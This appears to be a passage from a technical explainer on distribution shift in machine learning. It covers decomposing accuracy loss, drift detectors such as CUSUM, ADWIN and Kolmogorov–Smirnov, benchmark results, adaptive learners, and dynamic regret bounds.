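The average error is 20% at clinic A and 22% at clinic B, but this 2-point rise combines two larger changes in opposite directions. With the shared mix of patients, the error is 17% under clinic A's definition and 29.6% under clinic B's, so the new definition raises the error by 12.6 points. Clinic B's easier mix of patients lowers it by 10.6 points, of which 3 come from moving from clinic A's mix to the shared mix and 7.6 from moving from the shared mix to clinic B's.

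Real inputs have too many values for such a table. Cai and colleagues instead train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs, and give the most weight to cases it can't confidently assign to either group. They still need outcomes from the new population, but fewer than they would need to train a new model.

The remedy depends on which part is large. If the first part is large, the new population has more of the cases that were already difficult, and reweighting the old training data may help. If the third part is large, the new population has cases that were rare or absent in training, so the engineer should collect more of them. If the middle part dominates, the old data may be of little use without new labels or additional variables. The size of the middle part does not explain why P(Y | X) changed.

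A model's performance can also drop sharply for one group of people while its average performance changes little. "Who experiences large model decay and why?" (2025) presents a method for finding such groups.

### How often P(Y | X) changes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to tabular data (rows and columns, such as census records). Their five datasets covered income, health insurance, residential moves, taxi trips and traffic accidents. In most cases they trained a model in one place and tested it in another.

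They examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changes in P(Y | X) accounted for most of the loss in at least 80% of these pairs (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%). Their main examples vary considerably:

| Training and test data | Fall in accuracy (points) | Part due to P(Y \| X) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
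| Residential moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these changes. The California income model, for example, had no data on language, which affects earnings differently in Puerto Rico. Namkoong's lecture slides on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, show that adding language to the inputs improved predictions there. Part of the apparent concept shift was therefore a change in an unrecorded variable, as in confounder drift.

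Images are different, because people usually label a picture from what is in it, and the same picture gets the same label everywhere. This may be one reason the eye-disease algorithm remained accurate in India.

The 80% figure does not apply directly to deployed systems. It counts only pairs with large losses, and nearly all of them compare places, while most deployed models stay in one place over time. In the one example that compares two years, changed inputs caused most of the loss. But a single example is weak evidence, and the VA and Instacart cases, which also unfolded over time, both look more like changes in P(Y | X).

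Later work has added evidence but has not closed this gap. An August 2025 revision of the study, now called *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again finds that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common kind of shift. Methods that train for the worst case over a range of possible distributions did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y\|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the comparison to 7,650 pairs from three census datasets, but these are also shifts between places.

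### Failures that nobody records

The published cases cannot show how often deployed models fail, because nobody knows how many models are in use or how many of them are checked. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, write that hospitals commonly leave radiology tools unmonitored after installing them. Where monitoring exists, it often depends on user complaints or occasional audits, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, and so can miss problems. Official incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap because, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, few problems with medical devices get reported.

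How easily a failure is noticed also affects whether it is published. Michigan's nurses noticed the increase in alerts, and Instacart could check its predictions within hours. The VA's extra false positives caused no such disruption, and researchers found them only by studying five years of records. An increase in missed patients could go unnoticed for even longer.

Even organisations that monitor their models seldom publish the results. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors the 17 radiology algorithms it has built and put into use, and remark that few such accounts exist. The published cases may therefore understate the problem, because companies have reasons to keep failures private, or overstate it, because the owners of a model that keeps working have little reason to write a paper about it.

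## How does a system detect that its data have changed?

When nobody is in a position to notice a change, software has to detect it. Some drift detectors monitor the model's errors, which requires knowing the true outcome of each case soon after the prediction. Others compare recent inputs with older ones, which can be done without knowing the outcomes.

### Monitoring the errors

The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page on industrial inspection. Let eₜ be 1 if the model's prediction for case t is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let p₀ be the model's normal error rate. The test keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero and changes after every case:

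$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - p_0 - \delta)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold λ. A small tolerance δ keeps the sum from building up when the error rate is only slightly above normal.

Clinic A's rule from the opening example is wrong for 20% of patients. With a tolerance of 0.01, each wrong prediction adds 0.79 to the sum and each correct one subtracts 0.21. At the normal error rate the sum loses 0.01 per patient on average, so it keeps falling back towards zero. When the doctors adopt the stricter definition of the disease, the error rate rises to 41% and the sum gains 0.20 per patient. With a threshold of 50, the alarm comes after about 250 patients.

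The Page-Hinkley test is a version for cases where nobody knows the normal error rate. It replaces p₀ with ēᵢ, the average error rate up to case i, and raises an alarm when

$$m_t - \min_{i\le t} m_i > \lambda, \qquad m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(e_i - \bar e_i - \delta)$$

The drawback is that, after a change, the new errors also raise the average, so the sum grows more and more slowly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), another common error monitor, stores the lowest error rate so far and raises an alarm when the current rate is about three standard deviations above it.

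ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, compares averages instead of adding up evidence. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. ADWIN keeps a window of n recent errors and tries different ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. It raises an alarm if, for some cut, the two error rates differ by more than

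$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\alpha}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

where α limits the rate of false alarms. It then discards the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable, which makes smaller changes detectable, and shrinks after a change. With 1,000 older cases and α = 0.002, a rise of 21 percentage points crosses the threshold after about 200 new cases, and a rise of 33 points after about 70. Software versions usually take the variance of the errors into account and react sooner.

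An alarm from an error monitor does not show which kind of shift has occurred. The label shift in the clinic example raised the error rate to 28%, and CUSUM with the settings above would raise the same alarm after about 700 patients. The covariate shift lowered the error rate to 15%, so CUSUM would not raise an alarm.

### Comparing the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one variable. For every value x, it takes the share of old cases at or below x and the share of new cases at or below x, and it reports the largest gap between the two:

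$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

If 30% of a clinic's old patients and 50% of its new ones are aged 40 or under, D is at least 0.20. For two samples of 200 patients each from the same distribution, D would exceed 0.14 only about 5% of the time, so this difference would trigger an alarm.

The test covers one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in how variables are related. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares samples on several variables at once. It scores the similarity of pairs of cases, then compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the samples.

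A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones, like the one Cai and colleagues use to split up a loss of accuracy, can also detect change. The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) labels the older cases in its window 0 and the newer ones 1, trains a classifier on these labels and measures its AUROC. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and the AUROC stays near 0.5. A high AUROC triggers the alarm. The result depends on the classifier, and Khan and Sadaoui note that D3 is limited to linear changes in the inputs. Oda (2026) warns in *What Changed?* against giving the classifier any variable that simply increases with time, such as a record number, because it separates any two periods even when nothing else has changed.

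None of these tests can detect a pure change in P(Y | X), such as the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels. If P(X) has not changed, the chance of an alarm stays at the false-alarm rate, however much data the test receives.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced changes at known points. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when they abruptly rearranged the input columns, but its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 when they gave one class a different label.

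The detector also ranked 13.1 when Cerqueira and colleagues removed some of the cases in one class. They attribute both results to the detector's inability to observe changes that affect only the outcome. This explanation holds for the relabelling, but removing cases of one class also changes the mix of inputs, so the detector missed a change that the inputs could in principle have revealed.

### Delay against false alarms

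After a change, the CUSUM sum grows by Δe − δ per case on average, where Δe is the jump in the error rate. The expected delay is therefore about

$$\frac{\lambda}{\Delta e - \delta}$$

With a threshold of 50, a tolerance of 0.01 and a jump of 0.33, the delay is 50 / (0.33 − 0.01), or about 156 labelled cases. A lower threshold shortens the delay but lets chance runs of errors cause more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for clinic A's rule, using a standard approximation that treats the sum as a random walk.

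| Threshold λ | Patients until the alarm, after errors rise from 20% to 41% | Patients between false alarms, with errors steady at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | about 600 |
| 25 | 125 | about 15,000 |
| 50 | 250 | about 400,000 |

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Doubling the threshold from 25 to 50 doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than 20 times rarer. A high threshold is therefore worth using when changes are large but not when they are small, because with a threshold of 50, detecting a rise of 3 points would take 2,500 patients.

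These delays are counted in labelled cases, so any wait for outcomes adds to them. Oda tested a detector that uses outcomes. It detected a change after 1,300 cases when outcomes arrived immediately, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late.

Input tests produce false alarms mainly because engineers run so many of them. A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20. Daily tests on 14 independent variables will give at least one on about half of days. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which also makes real changes harder to detect.

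In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), Raj Shekhar Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 variables and no drift. The population stability index, a measure that banks use in credit scoring, performed worst. It sorts each variable into bins and compares the share of old and new cases in each bin. With 50 cases a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 cases it did so on 12 days, and with 250 on fewer than one day on average. Chance explains much of this, because with ten bins and 50 cases the index averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed, which is close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

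The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages, the test detected the change on up to 90% of days. A classifier-based test detected it on at most 46%, and MMD with default settings almost never did. Age was only one of 14 variables, which favours a test that examines each variable separately. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the correction's effect.

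### A forest that recovers before the alarm

The delay formula assumes that errors stay high until the alarm. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, using an adaptive random forest, that a model that keeps learning can break this assumption. Each tree in the forest sorts cases into groups called leaves and predicts from the labelled cases that have reached the same leaf. Every new labelled case updates its leaf. Each tree also has its own ADWIN detector. When the detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a replacement tree in the background, and it swaps that tree in once the detector confirms the drift.

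Minato and colleagues trained a forest of ten trees on a simple rule, then moved the rule's boundary so that the error rate jumped by a known amount. A separate CUSUM monitor tracked the forest's errors. With a threshold of 50, a tolerance of 0.01 and a jump of 0.33, errors had to stay high for about 156 cases to trigger an alarm. The forest recovered sooner, and the monitor detected none of the 100 drifts. It detected 18 when the researchers allowed only the first tree replacement, and 49 when they blocked all replacements.

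To see what had removed the errors, they replayed each stream from the moment of the change with parts of the forest switched off. Ordinary updates to the leaves of existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, and the first replacement for only 0.7%. Even so, there were 49 detections without the replacement and 18 with it, probably because in many runs the sum only just reached 50 without it.

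A larger drift can be harder to detect, because the forest recovers from it faster. The sum's peak averaged about 5 for the smallest jumps, 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, and 19 for a jump of 0.50. With a threshold of 25, the monitor missed every drift with a jump below 0.11, 8% of those near 0.33, and 96% of those at 0.50. A threshold of 8 caught nearly all drifts with jumps above 0.15. But the forest in this experiment made almost no errors before the change, and at that threshold a model with a normal error rate of 20% would set off a false alarm about every 600 cases.

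The problem affects detectors that need errors to accumulate. Minato and colleagues confirmed it for CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the distance between errors, and inferred it for DDM itself. It does not affect ADWIN or KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to older and newer stretches of the data. Both compare windows, so a short burst of errors can be enough to trigger them. On 1,080 simulated financial streams with one drift each, Page-Hinkley detected 932 drifts when it monitored a single decision tree and none when it monitored the adaptive forest. ADWIN detected 1,063 with the forest. Detectors that examine only the inputs are also unaffected, since the forest's recovery does not change what they measure.

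ADWIN's exemption depends on how often it runs its test. River, a popular software library for data streams, runs the test once every 32 cases by default. When the external monitor used that default and the forest tested after every case, the monitor missed more than half of the drifts with jumps above 0.35. When both tested after every case, it missed fewer than 5% of drifts with jumps above 0.30. KSWIN's weakness did not show on the simulated financial streams, which contained no errors before the drift. On streams with errors before the drift, KSWIN raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand cases and caught 71% of drifts, compared with 93% for CUSUM.

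On noisy real data the forest caused the opposite failure, false alarms. One stream from INSECTS, a collection of sensor recordings of flying insects made while the temperature changed, contained a single gradual drift. Page-Hinkley raised 7 alarms on this stream when it monitored one tree and 86 when it monitored the forest. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to needless tree replacements. A new tree has seen little data and makes many errors at first, which the monitor registers as drift.

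A forest that doesn't adapt keeps making errors after the data change, so the monitor can detect the change. In the simulations, using a fixed forest removed the blind spot, but after the largest change it was right only about 75% of the time, against 98% for the adaptive one. An operator could avoid that loss by running the fixed forest beside the adaptive one only to detect changes, which requires some extra computing.

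### How the window shapes the drift

The missed alarms in these simulations did not reduce accuracy, because the forest had already recovered. This raises the question of what a detector is for. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem, because the drift a detector finds depends on the window of data it uses.

Their example is a variable whose mean rises step by step from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that cuts this window in the middle compares two halves with means of roughly 2.5 and 7.5. Each half mixes several distributions, and the difference between their means is only half of the real change. With a cut near the end, the second part would represent the latest distribution well, but the first part would represent the starting one badly. Placing the cut correctly would require already knowing how the data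 had changed. The choice of window can even determine whether a detector finds drift at all. Public transport use follows a weekly pattern, so a detector that compares each day with the day before will find drift every weekend, while one that compares whole weeks may never find any.

Second, they argue that nobody can check most alarms, because real streams rarely come with a record of when the distribution changed. Higher accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the detector was right, though researchers often treat it as proof. An alarm usually leads to retraining on recent data, which helps when successive cases resemble each other, whether or not the distribution has changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues point to earlier benchmarks in which detectors that raised more alarms tended to give better accuracy, up to a point.

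They then compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams. Each method predicted every case before training on it. Ten of the methods paired a simple model, either naive Bayes or a single Hoeffding tree, with a detector and restarted the model after every alarm. Others had no detector, including two ordinary random forests that the researchers retrained from scratch at fixed intervals, usually every 50 cases. One forest was trained only on the cases since the last retraining, and the other on all past cases. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

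| Stream | Best of the ten detector pairs | Adaptive forest, updated after every case | Adaptive forest, updated at intervals | Batch forest, recent cases | Batch forest, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 86.7 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 78.2 |
| Forest cover | 87.0 | 89.4 | 69.7 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| INSECTS, abrupt | 63.7 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| INSECTS, incremental | 52.8 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
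| Keystroke | 77.5 | 87.4 | 77.0 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| Luxembourg | 90.2 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| MIRS | 66.9 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| NOAA weather | 73.0 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| Ozone | 92.4 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| Rialto | 55.8 | 72.8 | 63.3 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Yoga | 56.8 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 62.9 | 79.0 |

On nine of the 11 streams, at least one batch forest beat the best detector pair, even though that pair was chosen with hindsight. The adaptive forest, which has detectors inside it, did better and had the best median rank of all 22 methods, but it had the advantage of learning from each case immediately. When Gower-Winter and colleagues updated it on the same schedule as the batch forests, a batch forest scored highest on all 11 streams. On eight of them, this was the forest that kept all past data, which counts against the common advice to discard old data after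 a drift.

These results show that the choice of model matters more than the choice of detector, as do the tests by Khan and Sadaoui. On their streams with abrupt drift, a Hoeffding tree reached an AUROC of 0.60 or 0.61 with each of six window-based detectors, while an adaptive forest reached 0.94. The results are weaker evidence that detectors add nothing, because most of the comparisons change both the model and the detector. For a closer comparison, Gower-Winter and colleagues also restarted the two simple models at fixed intervals without a detector. Seven of the ten pairings of a simple model with a detector had a better median rank than the same model on a fixed schedule.

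More alarms do not always help either, because restarting a model throws away what it has learned, most of which may still be useful after a small drift. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, prove that for this reason even a perfect detector, with no delay and no false alarms, may not give the highest accuracy. On a stream of airline data, the model was right 48.6% of the time with a standard detector, which raised 36 alarms, and 58.3% of the time with their method, which raised three.

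After each alarm, that method runs three models side by side for a while. One assumes that the drift began earlier, one that the alarm came at the right time, and one that the alarm was false. The method lowers the threshold if the first model does best and raises it if the last does best. Lu and colleagues also prove that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one. This is true almost by definition, since a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one, and the proof doesn't guarantee that their method finds the best changing threshold.

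### Detectors compared on known changes

Because they lack verified drifts, researchers introduce changes at known times and record detections, false alarms and delays. Two large evaluations from 2026 do this, and no detector was best at everything in either.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. ADWIN detected the most drifts and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. Gradual drift was harder to detect than abrupt drift, as Cerqueira and colleagues also found.

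Results for some detectors differ between evaluations. In the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues, SEED and STEPD did best. SEED compares stretches of the error record much as ADWIN does, and STEPD compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy. Page-Hinkley was among the worst in those tests, even after tuning, but it had competitive overall scores with default settings in the tests by Iovine and colleagues. The two teams used different models, kinds of drift and scoring rules, and any of these could explain the different results.

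The ranking of drift detectors can depend on the model they monitor. In a preliminary test, Iovine and colleagues ran three detectors on one artificial stream with gradual drift and scored them by the time between false alarms, the delay in detecting drift and the share of drifts they caught. DDM ranked first when it monitored a naive Bayes model and last when it monitored a Hoeffding tree. Its false alarms were about 238,000 cases apart with naive Bayes and about 1,400 apart with the Hoeffding tree. For their main evaluation, they therefore used a very simple model that predicts from counts of recent cases, so that differences between the detectors would be easier to see. The resulting ranking may not hold for the model that someone actually uses.

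Both evaluations also supplied the true outcome right after every prediction. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, and that shuffling the data removed seasonal and other time-based patterns. Such patterns are likely to cause false alarms in practice, so the detectors may perform worse than they did in this study.

### What an alarm is good for

Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for detection, but they think its purpose should shift from establishing when something changed to understanding where and how it changed.

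Drift detectors can save work by triggering retraining only when they detect a change. Retraining at short intervals needs a steady supply of labels, and in medicine or fraud investigation each label can take an expert's time. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, found that constant retraining on a sliding window often gave the best predictions but took a lot of effort. They divided the cases into clusters, ran a separate ADWIN detector on each and retrained only when a cluster's detector raised an alarm. This cut retraining effort by up to 75% while keeping accuracy competitive. Separate detectors can also catch a decline that affects only one group.

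An alarm can also prompt a person to investigate. In the hospital systems described in the previous section, loss of calibration occurred alongside missing and late data. If laboratory results stop arriving on time, the best response may be to repair the data feed, but a model that retrains on a schedule will learn from the faulty data without alerting anyone. An adaptive model is also a liability if its adaptation keeps the monitor from detecting the change, even if its accuracy recovers. False alarms matter more when people must respond to them, because staff who receive too many begin to ignore them.

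The person or program that receives the alarm then needs to know what kind of change has occurred. Oda's detector addresses this with two classifiers that both try to tell old cases from new ones. One sees only the inputs, and the other sees the inputs and the outcome. Let Z record whether a case is old or new. The information that a case carries about Z splits into two parts:

$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X)$$

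The first part measures how far the inputs have moved. The second measures how much the outcome helps to tell old data from new once the inputs are known, and it is zero if P(Y | X) has not changed. Oda estimates this second part from how much the second classifier outperforms the first. In the clinic with the stricter definition, test results alone would not help to tell old patients from new ones, but adding the diagnoses would, because a patient who tests positive is now less likely to be diagnosed as ill.

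If the second part is large, the detector reports a change in P(Y | X), which calls for retraining. If only the first is large, it reports a change in the inputs. If the inputs have changed so much that old and new cases barely overlap, it reports that the two periods are not comparable, because the data can't show whether P(Y | X) is still the same.

Oda tested the method on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, ten for each of four situations: two kinds of concept shift, a covariate shift and no change. It gave no false alarms, detected every change and identified each kind correctly. With 40 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The method was slow, taking 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. WATCH, another method that distinguishes concept shift from covariate shift, detected one kind of concept shift within 34 to 51 cases but missed the other in 60% of runs.

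The diagnosis saved labels but did not improve accuracy. Under concept shift, a policy that retrained only when P(Y | X) had changed was exactly as accurate as one that retrained after every alarm. Under covariate shift, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, while the selective policy used none. On real INSECTS data, the detector detected changes in both the inputs and P(Y | X) at every documented drift, so the diagnosis would not have prevented any retraining.

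## How does a learner follow a relationship that keeps moving?

If true outcomes keep arriving, a model can adapt after every case instead of waiting for a detector to detect a change. The latest cases best represent the current relationship, but a model fitted to only a few of them mostly learns their noise. Including older cases reduces the effect of noise, but those cases may be out of date.

### How much of the past to use

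Suppose a learner estimates a mean that rises by d at every step, from observations with noise of variance s². It averages the last w observations. Noise adds s²/w to the expected squared error. The observations are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the mean by about dw/2, which adds the square of that amount:

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{s^2}{w} + \frac{d^2w^2}{4}, \qquad \text{smallest at } w = \left(\frac{2s^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

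With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window is about 27 observations and its error is 0.055. A window of 5 gives an error of 0.20, almost all from noise, and a window of 100 gives 0.26, almost all from lag. If the mean moved eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long and its error would quadruple.

The formula treats the target as a single moving number. Real models learn many things at once, and old cases remain useful for whatever has not changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that adding new cases and discarding old ones are separate parts of retraining. A random forest they trained only once, on the first 100 cases, was right 19.3% of the time on the INSECTS stream with incremental drift and 14.2% on Rialto. The two regularly retrained forests from the previous section exceeded 50% on INSECTS and 80% on Rialto, whether or not they discarded old cases. Adding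 new cases therefore brought most of the gain, partly because the initial 100 cases were too few.

Sometimes a very short memory works best. On the forest cover stream, predicting the last label again was right 91.4% of the time, more often than any of the learning methods, because successive cases are so alike.

### Forgetting at a steady rate

Exponential forgetting replaces the window with a gradual loss of weight. After each observation y, the learner moves its estimate m a fixed fraction g of the way towards it:

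$$m \leftarrow m + g\,(y - m)$$

An observation k steps old then has weight g(1 − g)ᵏ. Under steady drift, setting g = 2/w gives about the same error as a window of w, so the best g in the example is about 0.074. The learner needs to store only one number. After a sudden jump, exponential forgetting covers just over half the distance to the new value in 10 steps, while the window of 27 covers 37%. After 27 steps the window has caught up completely, but exponential forgetting still gives 13% of the weight to observations from before the jump. Both methods suit incremental drift at a fairly constant speed.

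A regression model has several coefficients, and the data may contain information about only some of them at any time. The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, handles this by tracking how uncertain each coefficient is. In the simplest case there is one coefficient β, which follows a random walk:

$$y_t = \beta_t x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \text{random step}$$

Let s² be the variance of the noise, q the variance of the random step and P the variance of the current estimate of β. At each step, P first grows by q. The filter then corrects the estimate in proportion to its prediction error:

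$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + K\,(y - \beta x), \qquad K = \frac{P x}{P x^2 + s^2}, \qquad P \leftarrow (1 - Kx)\,P$$

The electricity company from the earlier example wants to know how much power an hour of air conditioning takes. In winter nobody uses air conditioning, so x is 0 and P only grows. If P is 0.01 at the end of summer, q is 0.0001 and s² is 1, P reaches 0.025 after 150 days. On the first day with five hours of cooling, an error of 1 kilowatt-hour then moves the coefficient by 0.077, compared with 0.04 at the end of summer. The filter keeps last summer's estimate but corrects it more readily. Exponential forgetting at the rate above would have discarded almost everything learned about air conditioning.

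If x is always 1, K settles at a constant value and the filter becomes exponential forgetting. For random steps with a standard deviation of 0.01, that value is about 0.01. This is far below the 0.074 that suits a steady rise of 0.01 per step, because steps in random directions largely cancel. The filter therefore suits slow, irregular drift, if the user can estimate q and s². It adjusts too slowly after a jump, taking about 70 steps to cover half the distance when K is 0.01.

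### Finding the last change

These methods keep forgetting even when nothing changes. If a relationship stays constant for long periods and then jumps, a learner should use every case since the last jump and none from before it. Bayesian online change-point detection does this without picking one date for the jump. It keeps a probability for every possible number of cases since the last jump and, before each new case, allows a small chance h that another jump has just happened. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the new observation is, given the cases since that supposed jump, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

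Suppose the mean has long been 0, the noise is normal with variance 1, and the chance of a change at each step, h, is 1%. After a change, the new mean is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9. An observation of 3 is about 18 times as likely after a change as without one, so it raises the probability of a change from 1% to 15%. If the next observation is also 3, the probability rises to 92%. The learner averages its predictions over all the possibilities, which now gives about 2.6, whereas averaging over a window of 27 observations would give 0.2.

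This method suits abrupt drift. Slow drift breaks its assumption that the mean is constant between changes, so the method either uses outdated cases or restarts repeatedly. It is also sensitive to faulty data. In the example, a single reading of 5 would raise the probability of a change to over 99%, unless the noise model allowed for outliers.

### Combining models of different ages

An ensemble can avoid choosing one memory length by running several learners that started at different times. In *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2017) start a new learner at every step and predict with a weighted average of all the current learners. After each step, they multiply every learner's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights react. Suppose an old learner has 99% of the weight and a young one has 1%, and a change then makes the old one's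 loss 0.5 higher than the young one's at every step. With η = 1, the young learner has most of the weight after ten steps.

Running a learner for every past step would soon take too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues retire most of them on a schedule. In one version, 18 learners are running at step 486. Six started in the last six steps, eight started at every tenth step from 410 to 480, and four started at steps 100, 200, 300 and 400. Such an ensemble suits drift whose speed is unknown or varies. For recurring drift, an ensemble can instead store models from earlier periods and raise their weights when an old pattern returns.

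Cabrera Martin and colleagues conclude from more than 100 studies that adaptive ensembles consistently outperform static models when both the inputs and the relationship drift, although static models are a weak baseline.

Computing power may also limit how often a model can learn. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule that keeps a running total of computing use above the budget. It updates the model when the estimated benefit exceeds a threshold that rises with this total. If an update uses 1 unit of computing and the budget is 0.1 units per step, one update leaves an excess of 0.9 units, which takes nine steps to clear. In simulated drift on three image datasets and one text dataset, this rule gave higher accuracy than four other update policies while staying within the budget.

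### Loss against the best choice at each moment

Theorists compare such methods by their *regret*, the extra loss compared with some ideal. The older measure, static regret, uses the best single choice for the whole period as that ideal, which can be a poor standard under drift. Suppose the loss from choosing x is x² in the first half of the period and x² − 2x in the second. The best choice is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, but the best fixed choice is 0.5. A learner that always chose 0.5 would have zero static regret, yet its loss at every step would be 0.25 higher than that of the best choice for that step.

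*Dynamic regret* compares the learner with the best choice at each moment. If fₜ(x) is the cost of x at step t and xₜ is the learner's choice, then over T steps

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[f_t(x_t)] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_x f_t(x)$$

For a prediction model, x stands for its parameters and fₜ for its expected error. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the total change in the cost functions to a *variation budget* V:

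$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_x |f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x)| \le V$$

The analysis assumes that the costs are convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts), that their values and slopes are bounded, and that each minimum lies inside the permitted range of choices. The learner knows V in advance and, after each choice, sees the slope of the cost at that point plus random noise of finite variance. Under these assumptions, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

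One way to achieve this rate is to restart an ordinary learning algorithm every Δ steps. Within each block, the algorithm's regret against the best fixed choice is about √Δ. There are T/Δ blocks, so this adds T/√Δ in total. The best fixed choice also becomes outdated within a block, which adds at most 2ΔV. Setting Δ = (T/V)^(2/3) balances the two parts, just as the best window balanced noise against lag. For a million steps, leaving out constants:

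| Total change V | Steps between restarts | Regret | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Besbes and colleagues reach the same rate without restarts by using gradient descent with a constant step size proportional to (V/T)^(1/3). For squared error, gradient descent with a constant step size is exponential forgetting. The usual step sizes, which shrink over time, can do badly because the learner eventually stops responding to change.

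Regret must grow with V, whatever algorithm the learner uses. Besbes and colleagues prove this with a case in which a coin toss at the start of each block chooses between two nearly flat cost functions with minima far apart. The functions are so similar that the learner can't reliably tell from the noisy slopes within one block which of them applies, and what it learns there doesn't help after the next toss. A larger V allows shorter blocks and larger differences in cost, so the unavoidable loss grows. If V grows in proportion to T, the average loss per step never shrinks towards zero. Besbes and colleagues note that the problems people usually solve with Kalman filters are of this kind. The filter can still be useful there, but its error does not vanish.

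The rate improves to √(VT) if the costs are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. With V = 1 and a million steps, that would be about 1,000 instead of 10,000.

### When nobody knows how much will change

A wrong guess for V can greatly increase the upper bound on a learner's regret. If the learner expects V = 1 over a million steps but the true value is about 32, the bound is around 316,000, compared with 32,000 for a correct guess. Besbes and colleagues left open whether a method could do nearly as well without knowing V.

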